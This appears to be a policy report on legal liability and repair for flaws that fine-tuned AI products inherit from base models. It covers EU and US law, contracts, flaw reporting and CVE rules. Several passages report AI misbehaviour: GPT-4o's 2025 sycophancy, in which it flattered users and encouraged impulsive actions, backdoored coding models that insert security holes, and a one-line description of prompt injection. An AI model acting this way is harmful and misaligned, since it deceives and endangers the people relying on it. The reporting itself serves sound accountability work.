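Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including those at most hospitals. In 2024 the health department issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers any tool a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, whether or not the FDA regards it as a device, so it covers some software that the four tests exclude from FDA review.

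Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

This wording suits older tools, such as a kidney function formula that includes the patient's race, but it fits an inherited flaw badly. The patient-message model receives only the text of a message, not the patient's race or national origin. It may still infer something closely related from the dialect, but a hospital could plausibly argue that the duty to identify such tools doesn't apply. The rule's general ban on discrimination through these tools would still apply, and the dialect's speakers might well share a race or national origin.

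The department judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts by considering the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. So a hospital that was not warned about the dialect would be easier to excuse. The developer and the software firm are better placed to discover the flaw, but they generally have no duties under this rule unless they receive federal health funding.

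A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling did not affect the duties concerning race and national origin, which appear to remain in force.

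## Who pays when an inherited flaw causes harm?

In the EU, a patient hurt by an inherited flaw can claim compensation from the company that sold the finished product, and often from the base-model developer too. In the US, the developer's liability is much less certain. Contracts between the companies determine who ultimately bears the cost, and their terms usually favour the developer.

### What does the EU's new directive cover?

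The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took every care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text set the date a day later, until a correction in May 2026.)

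Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly treats it as one. Under its recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

The directive's recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that a file of weights is only information because it does nothing until other software runs it. This argument would probably fail, because the directive also covers components. A component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that becomes part of a product, and the weights produce the patient-message product's rankings.

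The limits on the type of harm matter more. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't impose liability for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves, so it doesn't cover many inherited flaws.

| Inherited flaw | Resulting harm | Does the directive cover it? |
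|---|---|---|
| Weak grasp of a dialect in a triage product | Delayed treatment for a heart attack | Yes |
| Factual gap in a pharmacy chatbot | Poisoning from a made-up dose | Yes |
| Backdoor in a coding model | Loss of a family's photographs | Yes, if they can't recover them free of charge |
| Social bias in a tool that drafts references | A lost job | No |
| Memorised phone number | Loss of privacy | No, though data protection law may help |
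| Political slant in a homework app | Misinformed pupils | No |

People with uncovered losses can still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination or negligence.

### When is a triage product defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is meant for. If its purpose is to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so, which is relevant to a product designed to pick out urgent messages.

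A wrong ranking does not by itself prove a defect. The product misranks 5 percent of ordinary messages, and the software firm could reasonably argue that nobody expects a triage system to be perfect. The firm would find that much harder to argue for messages in the dialect, because the product misranks 30 percent of them.

A warning in the instructions that nobody has validated the product for the dialect may not protect the firm from liability either. The European Union explains in the recitals that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes use during lapses of concentration.

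If one patient wins, that could also help others. The recitals allow a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule seems to fit hospitals that use the same version of the software, because they all have the same weights. It would be hard to justify including another company's product in the series just because it shares a base model, since fine-tuning may have removed the flaw.

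### Can the patient claim from the firm, the developer or both?

As the manufacturer of the finished product, the software firm is liable for defects in the components it chose to integrate, as well as for its own mistakes. It therefore can't avoid liability by proving that the dialect flaw came from the base model.

The base-model developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the firm's product defective. Liability is then joint and several, so the patient can collect the full amount from either company. If a court awards €1 million and the firm is bankrupt, the patient can recover all of it from the developer.

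| Base model and source of the flaw | Claim against the software firm | Claim against the base-model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model sold for a fee, with a defect that the product inherited | Yes | Yes |
| Free open-weight model that a company released as part of its business, with the same defect | Yes | Probably, though the developer may deny that the release was commercial |
| Free and open-source model from a university, outside any commercial activity | Yes | No |
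| Sound base model, with a flaw that came from the firm's own data | Yes | No |
| Base model that was safe enough for general use but unsuitable for triage | Yes | Probably not |

If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from whoever imported the defective product or component, or from the developer's authorised representative in the EU. It isn't obvious who counts as the importer when a firm downloads a model from a foreign website.

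The hospital is normally neither a manufacturer nor an importer, so the patient would have to sue it under national rules on medical negligence. But it becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the firm's control and then puts it into service. A nurse's failure to check the ranking doesn't reduce what the firm owes the patient, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The firm may still recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

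### Does a free open-weight model change the answer?

Using a free model never relieves the software firm of liability, but it can leave the patient with nobody else to claim from. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, lawmakers intend that company, not the original developer, to be liable for defects in the software.

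The directive also covers products supplied without payment in the course of business, such as in a sponsoring campaign, an example given in the recitals. Posting software on an open repository counts as supplying it to the market only if this is done in the course of a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research is therefore fairly safe. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service is in a weaker position, though it could point out that lawmakers wanted to avoid discouraging open releases.

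The exemption also depends on the model's licence. Lawmakers describe free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model whose licence bans certain uses may not fit that description. It is also unclear what counts as a model's "source code" when its developer publishes the weights but not the training data or code. A strict court could decide that many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption.

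In the patient-message case, the base model's status therefore matters most if the firm can't pay. If the model came from a university and the firm is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient may get nothing under the directive. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but they don't have to.

### What does the patient have to prove?

The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. This would be very difficult without access to the companies' records, so the directive makes it easier in several ways:

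- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
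- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. A patient who relies on the last one doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The product's error rates would help to show causation. Suppose the product ranks 30 of every 100 urgent messages in the dialect too low, compared with 5 of every 100 from everyone else. About 25 of the 30 errors, or 83 percent, would then come from the flaw, so it is the likely cause of any one of them. The patient would also have to show that the delay made the injury worse, which is a medical question and may be harder to answer.

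The firm may never have calculated error rates by dialect. Lawmakers expected that courts could require new documents that compile or classify existing evidence, so a court might order the firm to sort its test results by dialect. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), which the law firm Covington updated in August 2026, shows that national approaches differ. Denmark's draft law expressly allows such orders, while Finland's proposal limits them to how a company presents evidence it already has.

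The patient has good reason to sue both companies, because these disclosure rules apply only to defendants and the firm can't hand over training data or test results it never received. If the developer isn't a defendant, the patient may be unable to get its records unless national law provides another way.

The AI Act's high-risk rules could also make proof easier once they apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. If the firm had failed to report accuracy for the groups its product was meant to serve, the patient could argue that it breached a mandatory safety rule. A breach of existing medical device law might have the same effect now. A base-model developer's failure to supply documentation under Article 53 is less likely to count, because that duty is less directly about preventing injuries.

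### Which defences could work?

The developer's best defence is that the product's design is at fault. A component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect is due to the finished product's design or to the product maker's instructions. The developer could argue that its model was safe enough for drafting letters and became dangerous only when the software firm used it to manage a queue of patients.

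This argument is strong if the developer advised against medical use and disclosed the model's weakness with dialects, but much weaker if the developer advertised the model for triage. In cases between these, a court would have to decide, with little to guide it, how safe a general-purpose component should be when its maker can't foresee every use.

Either company could try the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence should fail for the dialect flaw, since 200 test messages would probably have revealed it. It could succeed for a well-hidden backdoor if no known method could have found it without the trigger.

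Member states may exclude this defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept it in their laws or drafts, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but Finland has not. A patient hurt by an undetectable backdoor might therefore win in Finland but lose in Sweden on the same facts.

A company can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after its product reached the market. This defense rarely works for an inherited flaw, because the flaw was there from the start. Nor does it protect a host whose later update introduced the flaw, because the host still controlled the software.

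A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product has a separate defence if the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. The software firm that fine-tuned the model probably can't use this defence for an inherited flaw, because it sells a product of its own, which makes it an ordinary manufacturer. The defence would also be awkward to apply to a neural network, because retraining the whole network changes nearly every parameter, even if the model handles the dialect exactly as badly as before.

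### Which countries have adopted the directive?

The directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have to adopt theirs by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, gives this count:

| Progress by August 2026 | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
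| Draft law prepared | 12 | Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Poland |
| First steps taken | 7 | Austria, France, Ireland |
| No known public progress | 5 | Spain, Portugal, Greece |

Germany has since adopted its law, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft until 12 November, but there was still no government bill on 4 December. Other countries may also have acted since August.

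A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts there would have to apply existing national law, though they must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The start date also complicates claims over inherited flaws, because a product is often newer than its base model. If the base model reached the EU market in 2024 and the software firm's product in 2027, the new rules clearly govern the claim against the firm. The developer could argue that the old directive still governs the claim against it, and reopen the dispute over whether software is a product. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, so the patient's claim against the developer could end three years before the claim against the firm.

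### The component parts doctrine in the US

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, which have long dealt with suppliers of parts. Under the component parts doctrine, a supplier is liable for harm from a finished product in two situations. Either the part was defective and caused the harm, or the supplier played a substantial role in integrating the part, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

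The base-model developer would be liable in the patient-message case if a court considered the model itself defective, which is uncertain for a general model that works well for most purposes. If the model wasn't defective, the developer's liability would depend on its role in building the triage product. A developer that only published its weights on a website played no part in the integration, but one whose engineers helped choose the fine-tuning data and set the urgency thresholds might have played a part.

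Ordinary cooperation with the maker of the final product usually isn't enough to make a component supplier liable. In a Florida case, a court found that a manufacturer of car seats had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car merely by designing them with the car company, since most components are designed to work inside something else. By the same reasoning, a model developer shouldn't become liable just because it offers a fine-tuning tool or answers technical questions.

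### Google's role in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most prominent attempt to apply this doctrine to a language model was a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and Google, where the company's founders had previously worked on language models.

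In May 2025, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge allowed the claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed. Garcia alleged that:

- the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google"
- Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development
- Google's cloud service supplied specialised computing power without which the product could not have existed
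- the model's humanlike manner made the app defective and led to Sewell's death

At this stage the judge had to accept these allegations as true, so the ruling means they would be enough to make Google liable if Garcia proved them. It didn't decide whether Google did any of these things. Google denied making the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

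The limits of the ruling matter at least as much to base-model developers. The judge noted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. The judge compared this to a drug company, which doesn't supply a part to a generic competitor just because the competitor copies its label. Developers of open-weight models would surely cite this passage, but it may not help them much, because a firm that downloads weights puts the developer's actual parameters into its product, which is closer to installing a part than to copying an idea.

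The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its earlier model, and on computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. Routine services that anyone can buy don't count as substantial help. A developer that knows its model has a serious flaw and works closely with a customer selling that model to the public could therefore face an aiding and abetting claim as well as a product liability claim.

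Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before any trial, so the court never decided who was liable. They did not disclose the terms. The order is one trial judge's ruling on one complaint, and other courts don't have to follow it. The facts were also unusual. Google had licensed the start-up's model and rehired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal, whereas many fine-tuners have never spoken to the developer of their base model.

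### Employers and vendors in *Mobley v. Workday*

Product liability offers little help to someone denied a job because of an inherited bias. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that the screening software Workday sells to employers discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday says that it only supplies tools and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

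In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The court reasoned that employers had handed part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting candidates, to Workday's software. It didn't decide whether the software discriminated, and its ruling leaves employers responsible under discrimination law for how they hire.

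The agency argument probably applies only to the vendor. If a vendor builds its screening tool on another company's base model, the employers have delegated their hiring to the vendor, and the base-model developer might not even know the tool exists. A rejected applicant would need a different argument to hold the developer liable, even if the bias began in the base model.

### California's AB 316 and its case against OpenAI

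Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to the base-model developer, the software firm and the hospital.

AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. In the patient-message case, nobody could use the model's autonomy as a defence, but the firm could blame the developer for the dialect flaw, and the developer could blame the firm for using the model in triage.

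California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, according to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. The case follows alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's own agents and models. A ruling on what precautions developers owe the public could help people hurt by downstream products, but the state's allegations don't depend on another company's fine-tuning.

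### Has a court held a base-model developer liable?

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have held a base-model developer liable for a flaw in another company's fine-tuned product. Garcia's case came closest to testing this question, but it ended in a settlement, and Character Technologies had developed its own model rather than simply fine-tuning one of Google's. The Tennessee teenagers' class action tests the question more directly. The teenagers first sued xAI, the maker of Grok, then added Stability AI in July 2026, alleging that another company's app relied on Stability AI's models. The court has not yet ruled on the question.

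The lack of judgments doesn't mean developers are safe from liability. The EU's new directive doesn't apply yet, and a claimant who can't identify the base model doesn't know which developer to sue. A developer that fears an unfavourable precedent also has good reason to settle the strongest cases.

### How do licences and contracts move the cost?

After paying the patient, the software firm can try to recover some or all of the money from the developer. The directive leaves this to national law, which generally gives companies a good deal of freedom to agree on their own terms. (The written agreement with suppliers under Article 25 of the AI Act covers information and technical help, and need not settle who pays.)

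The table compares three common arrangements, assuming that the firm has paid the patient €1 million and spends €40,000 a year on a hosted model.

| Arrangement | Usual terms | Likely cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| "As is" open licence, such as Apache 2.0 | No warranty and no liability for damage, unless the law requires it or the developer has agreed to it in writing | €1 million, unless national law overrides the disclaimer |
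| Standard terms for a hosted model | Few warranties, and a cap on liability that is often equal to the past year's fees | At least €960,000 |
| Negotiated indemnity that covers injuries from defects in the model | The developer pays for specified claims up to a limit, if the firm used the model as agreed | Nothing, if the limit is high enough and no exclusion applies |

A small firm is unlikely to get an indemnity like the last one. Model hosts typically offer indemnities that cover copyright claims over the model's output, and these often exclude problems that arise from the customer's changes. They wouldn't cover harm to a patient who waited too long for treatment.

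Hosts' terms can also move the cost in the opposite direction. Many require business customers to indemnify the host against claims arising from the customer's own product. If the patient sued only the host and won €1 million, the host could then demand the money from the software firm. Joint liability would have helped the patient get compensation, but if the firm was solvent, the developer of the flawed model would have paid nothing in the end.

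None of these terms can take away the patient's own claim. Under the directive, a contract can't limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. American courts generally don't let a contract between two companies block an injury claim by someone who never agreed to it. Many legal systems won't enforce a disclaimer between companies for deliberate wrongdoing, and some won't enforce one for gross negligence either. A developer that knowingly hid a dangerous flaw might therefore have to reimburse the firm despite an "as is" licence.

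The directive's one special rule about recourse between companies protects small suppliers. If a small or very small company supplies defective software for a larger product, it can rely on a contract in which the product's manufacturer gave up the right to recover the cost from it. Lawmakers wanted to support innovation by small software companies. A start-up that fine-tunes a model for a large device maker could benefit, but the rule doesn't help a small firm that builds on a large developer's model. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

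A firm that can't negotiate an indemnity can still ask for information. Reed Smith advises companies to secure contractual access to whatever they may need to defend a claim, and to check whether their insurance covers software. The developer's dialect test results would be particularly valuable to the software firm, because they could show that the model was already defective when the firm received it. But if the firm had read the results before selling the product, they would also be evidence that it knew about the defect.

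## Who can fix an inherited flaw, and how does the fix reach users?

Every organisation in the supply chain can do something about an inherited flaw, but only those that can change the model's parameters can remove it. If one company runs the model for everybody, a repair can reach users within days. If companies have downloaded the model, each has to repair its own copy, and some will never hear that they need to.

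### Five possible repairs

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes recourse, which stops a harm, from repair, which corrects it. Filtering a model's output or withdrawing the product only stops the harm. The other options below can correct the flaw itself.

| Option | Who can do it | Access it needs | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the base model | Base-model developer | The parameters, and preferably the original data and tests | Abilities that other products rely on |
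| Correct the fine-tuning data and retrain | Fine-tuner | The parameters or the host's tuning tools, and examples that contradict the flaw | Accuracy on other inputs |
| Filter inputs or outputs | System maker or host | Only the messages that go in and out | Harmless messages that the filter delays or blocks |
| Replace the base model | Fine-tuner or system maker | Another suitable model and the fine-tuning data | Settings chosen for the old model; the new one may have other flaws |
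| Withdraw the product | System maker, host or deployer | Control over whether people can use it | Work that depends on the product |

The developer can retrain the base model without repeating all 15 trillion tokens of training. In the patient-message case, it could train the existing model a little further on text in the dialect and release the result as a new version. It would then have to check that the new version was no worse in other uses, many of which it can't observe.

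The software firm is probably better placed to fix this flaw. It can collect patients' messages with correct urgency labels, and experiments on bias suggest that such data often work. A quicker fix would be a filter that recognises the dialect and sends those messages straight to a nurse. If the filter catches 90 percent of the 200 dialect messages in every 10,000 and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, the nurse has to read 474 messages, and the filter misses only about 6 of the 60 misranked dialect messages.

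The firm could build this filter without access to the model's parameters, so the filter would also work with a hosted model. But a filter made from the same base model might miss exactly the messages it should catch.

Replacing the base model can be expensive. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a company may have to retrain and re-evaluate its product, rebuild its engineering processes and retrain its staff. The replacement may also share the fault. In a hypothetical case they describe, a hospital changes the supplier of its sepsis warning model, but the new model relies on the same faulty transcription software.

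Withdrawal is the only option in the table that the hospital can carry out alone. It works immediately, but every patient loses whatever benefit the product had.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

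- 24–25 April (Thursday and Friday): OpenAI rolled out the update.
- 27 April (Sunday night): it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm.
- 28 April (Monday): it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users didn't have to install anything or even know about the problem. OpenAI could also start with a quick fix to the instructions and then replace the model, which takes longer.

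OpenAI's tests before release had missed the fault. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

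The speed of this repair somewhat overstates how quickly hosts could fix inherited flaws. OpenAI could restore a better, earlier version because its later training had introduced or worsened the fault. If a model has misread a dialect since its first release, the host has no good version to restore and has to create one.

OpenAI also controlled the model, the app and the instructions, so it didn't need another company's agreement to make the fix. A business that builds on a hosted model depends on the host's decision, and the host can spread a new fault as quickly as it can remove an old one. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and that its release notes lacked detail. It promised to explain known limitations when it announces future updates, which would help businesses that use its models decide what to test.

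### Perplexity's repair of DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to repair another company's open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, which avoided or slanted its answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) locates this censorship in both the model's parameters and filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers in its official app. A company that downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour but not the filters.

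According to eWeek, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 sensitive topics, collected prompts likely to produce censored answers, and trained the model to respond more openly. When the researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model repeated China's claim to Taiwan and avoided the financial question. The retrained model, R1 1776, discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

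Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether it evaded the questions or gave sanitised answers. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it removed the censorship and reports that the model performed as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

A later study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), found that the flaw could return in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Meta trained the base model (Llama 3.3), DeepSeek fine-tuned it for reasoning, and Perplexity then retrained the result. Meta's model answered questions on the politically sensitive topics, so the censorship probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

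Rager and colleagues compared two copies of Perplexity's model, one that stored each parameter in 16 bits and one quantized to 8 bits, meaning its parameters were rounded to save memory and computing. The 8-bit copy refused questions in 10 groups of politically sensitive topics, including a request to explain the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but served the 8-bit one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

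Rounding could plausibly undo a repair that depends on small changes. For example, if the 8-bit format could store only multiples of 0.01 and retraining moved a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding would return it to 0.50. Rager and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause, but their result is a strong reason to test the exact version that customers will use.

The study doesn't show that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 1776 kept the flaw, and Perplexity's tests don't show that every related flaw was removed. For example, tests of evasive answers, mathematics and reasoning could miss the insecure code that CrowdStrike linked to mentions of Tibet.

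### Why old copies keep the flaw

Perplexity's repair did not change the copies of DeepSeek-R1 that other companies were already using. Even if DeepSeek itself had corrected R1, each company would have had to learn about the new version and choose to install it.

A fine-tuner can't just replace the old base model with the corrected one, because its own training has changed the old model's parameters. It has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. Retraining may produce a different result even with the same data, and an urgency threshold chosen for the old model may put too many or too few messages at the front of the queue. A medical device maker may also need regulatory permission.

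Instead of retraining, the fine-tuner could subtract the old base model's parameters from those of the corrected base model and add the difference to its own model's parameters. In the three-weight linear model, this would fully correct the dialect weight, because fine-tuning never changed it. In a large network, the fine-tuner's changes and the developer's correction may interfere with each other, so the combined model would need the same tests as a retrained one.

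Each of these steps reduces the share of products that get a correction. Suppose all fine-tuners have the same number of customers. If 60 percent of fine-tuners hear about a correction, 70 percent of those retrain, and 80 percent of their customers install the update, only about a third of the products in use get the correction.

Developers also build new versions of repaired models. In November 2025, R1 1776's page on Hugging Face listed 11 further fine-tuned models and 12 quantized versions. Given what happened to the smaller model, the quantized versions may not all have kept the repair. Hosting doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a customer's fine-tuned version of a hosted model has its own parameters, and the host may have to retrain it separately.

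### Where a flaw report stops

Repair can begin only when someone able to fix the flaw learns of it. In the patient-message case, a report would have to pass from the patient to the hospital, then to the software firm, then to the base-model developer.

**From the patient to the hospital.** The patient knows that the reply came too late but probably doesn't know that a model ranked the message. A complaint about a slow reply gives the hospital little reason to suspect the software.

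**From the hospital to the software firm.** The hospital may have a legal duty to report a serious incident, but one wrong ranking isn't good evidence of a systematic flaw, because the model also misranks 5 percent of ordinary messages. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that reports about machine learning, unlike ordinary software reports, must meet a standard of statistical validity. A few cases may be enough, though. If the hospital checked 20 dialect messages and found 6 misranked, a 5 percent error rate would produce at least that many errors in only about one in 3,000 such checks.

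**From the software firm to the developer.** A report of a flaw is most likely to stop at this step. Once the firm has repaired its own copy, it has little to gain from telling the developer, and a written account of the flaw could help somebody sue the firm. If the firm downloaded the model, it may have no contact at the developer. The developer's address for security reports may be the wrong place to send a complaint about dialects.

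A developer that accepts a fine-tuner's report of a flaw can warn other fine-tuners that are customers of its hosted service. For companies that downloaded its weights, it can only publish a notice and hope they read it.

Hopkins and colleagues similarly warn that people who are harmed may be passed from one company's support channel to another's, while each company blames a different part of the chain. In their view, a remedy will happen only if it is achievable and the necessary parties agree to it or are compelled to accept it. A hospital may want a correction it can't make, while the developer could make it but doesn't consider it urgent.

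An invented healthcare example shows how a supplier might never learn about the harm its product causes. A company updates software that transcribes doctors' speech. The update improves the software overall but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, and another company's sepsis model then underestimates the risk to some patients. Hospitals cancel their contracts with the sepsis company, which may not know that the transcription company exists. The firm that runs the records system is best placed to notice the problem, because it deals with the hospitals and both companies. The example can't show how often reports fail to reach suppliers, but each step is realistic.

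*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to how outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies the flaw might affect.

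The last proposal matters most for inherited flaws. A good form would help the software firm write to the developer, but it wouldn't get the warning to the other firms that use the same base model. Even shared infrastructure could reach only companies that had registered the models they use, so it would work much better if companies also kept bills of materials.

### Can a learned flaw get a CVE number?

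Software security already has a system of this kind. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a public record, so everyone can refer to the same fault and check whether it affects them. Several hundred organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers.

The CVE system would suit inherited flaws in several ways. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), products that are vulnerable because they share the same code also share one CVE number. An organisation that assigns these numbers should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier of a vulnerable component, and it can't refuse a number solely because the technology is AI.

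However, the rules cover only security. A vulnerability must be something a person can exploit to damage "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", or that lets someone violate a security policy. A fault without a security impact should not get a number. The dialect flaw endangers patients, but it doesn't give an attacker access to anything, so it almost certainly doesn't qualify. Political slant and missing facts don't either.

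A backdoor has a better chance of getting a CVE number, because the rules allow one for a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* likewise treats deliberately poisoned models as the one possible exception to its position that models should not get CVE numbers. NVIDIA argues that other weaknesses, such as bias and memorised data, are statistical behaviours of models in general, and that a number for one model would only restate a known problem.

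This argument works fairly well for attacks that succeed against almost any model. It is much weaker for the dialect flaw, because another model might handle the dialect well, and a buyer would want to know which model to avoid. Nvidia also publishes its own models, so it would have to deal with these reports itself.

A better argument for keeping bias out of the CVE system is that security teams may be the wrong people to assess it. They are also busy. Participants at a July 2026 forum told the CVE Program (2026) that AI tools were producing many more reports, including duplicates and false alarms, and that current demands were hard to sustain.

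Changes in 2026 dealt mainly with ordinary software vulnerabilities:

- On 1 April the programme started a pilot to record how a vulnerability in a component affects the products that contain it, according to a repost of the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026).
- New rules took effect on 25 August. Their list of significant revisions covers matters such as insecure default settings and duplicate requests, but not bias or other learned flaws.
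- The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for leading AI companies to assign numbers to vulnerabilities that they find with AI. It doesn't cover flaws that their models have learned.

A record like the one in the April pilot would also work for learned flaws, because it could list which products still had the flaw after fine-tuning.

The CVE system accepts many faults in AI applications. By November 2026, a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, had linked 29 vulnerabilities to the category for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. These entries are consistent with a working group's report to the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications rather than in models.

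Cattell and Ghosh propose a separate process for machine learning, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They chose the word "flaw" because it is broader than "vulnerability" and would include bias. This seems better than stretching the definition of a security fault, but it would need a register that companies check as routinely as CVE records, and none seems to exist yet.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

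The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is open-source. The manufacturer will also have to deal with the vulnerability in its own product and, if it has developed a fix, share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer.

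The Act applies in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.
- The duty to tell a component's maintainer starts on 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act.

Suppose Cursor discovered in 2028 that a base model from Moonshot contained a backdoor that inserted security holes into customers' code. Cursor would probably have to tell Moonshot and share any fix it had made. But the Act defines software as computer code, and a lawyer could argue that a file of parameters isn't code. That would be an odd result, since the parameters would be producing the security holes.

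Most learned flaws fall outside this duty because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. For example, a model's failure to understand a patient who describes chest pain in a dialect doesn't involve an attack. The table gives the likely position for each kind of inherited flaw.

| Inherited flaw | Can it get a CVE number? | Must a manufacturer report it to the component's maintainer from December 2027? |
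|---|---|---|
| Social bias, including poor understanding of a dialect | No | No, unless an attacker can exploit it |
| Political slant | No | No |
| Factual gap | No | No |
| Memorised private data | Doubtful; a leak harms confidentiality, but Nvidia treats memorisation as normal behaviour | Possibly, if an attacker can extract the data |
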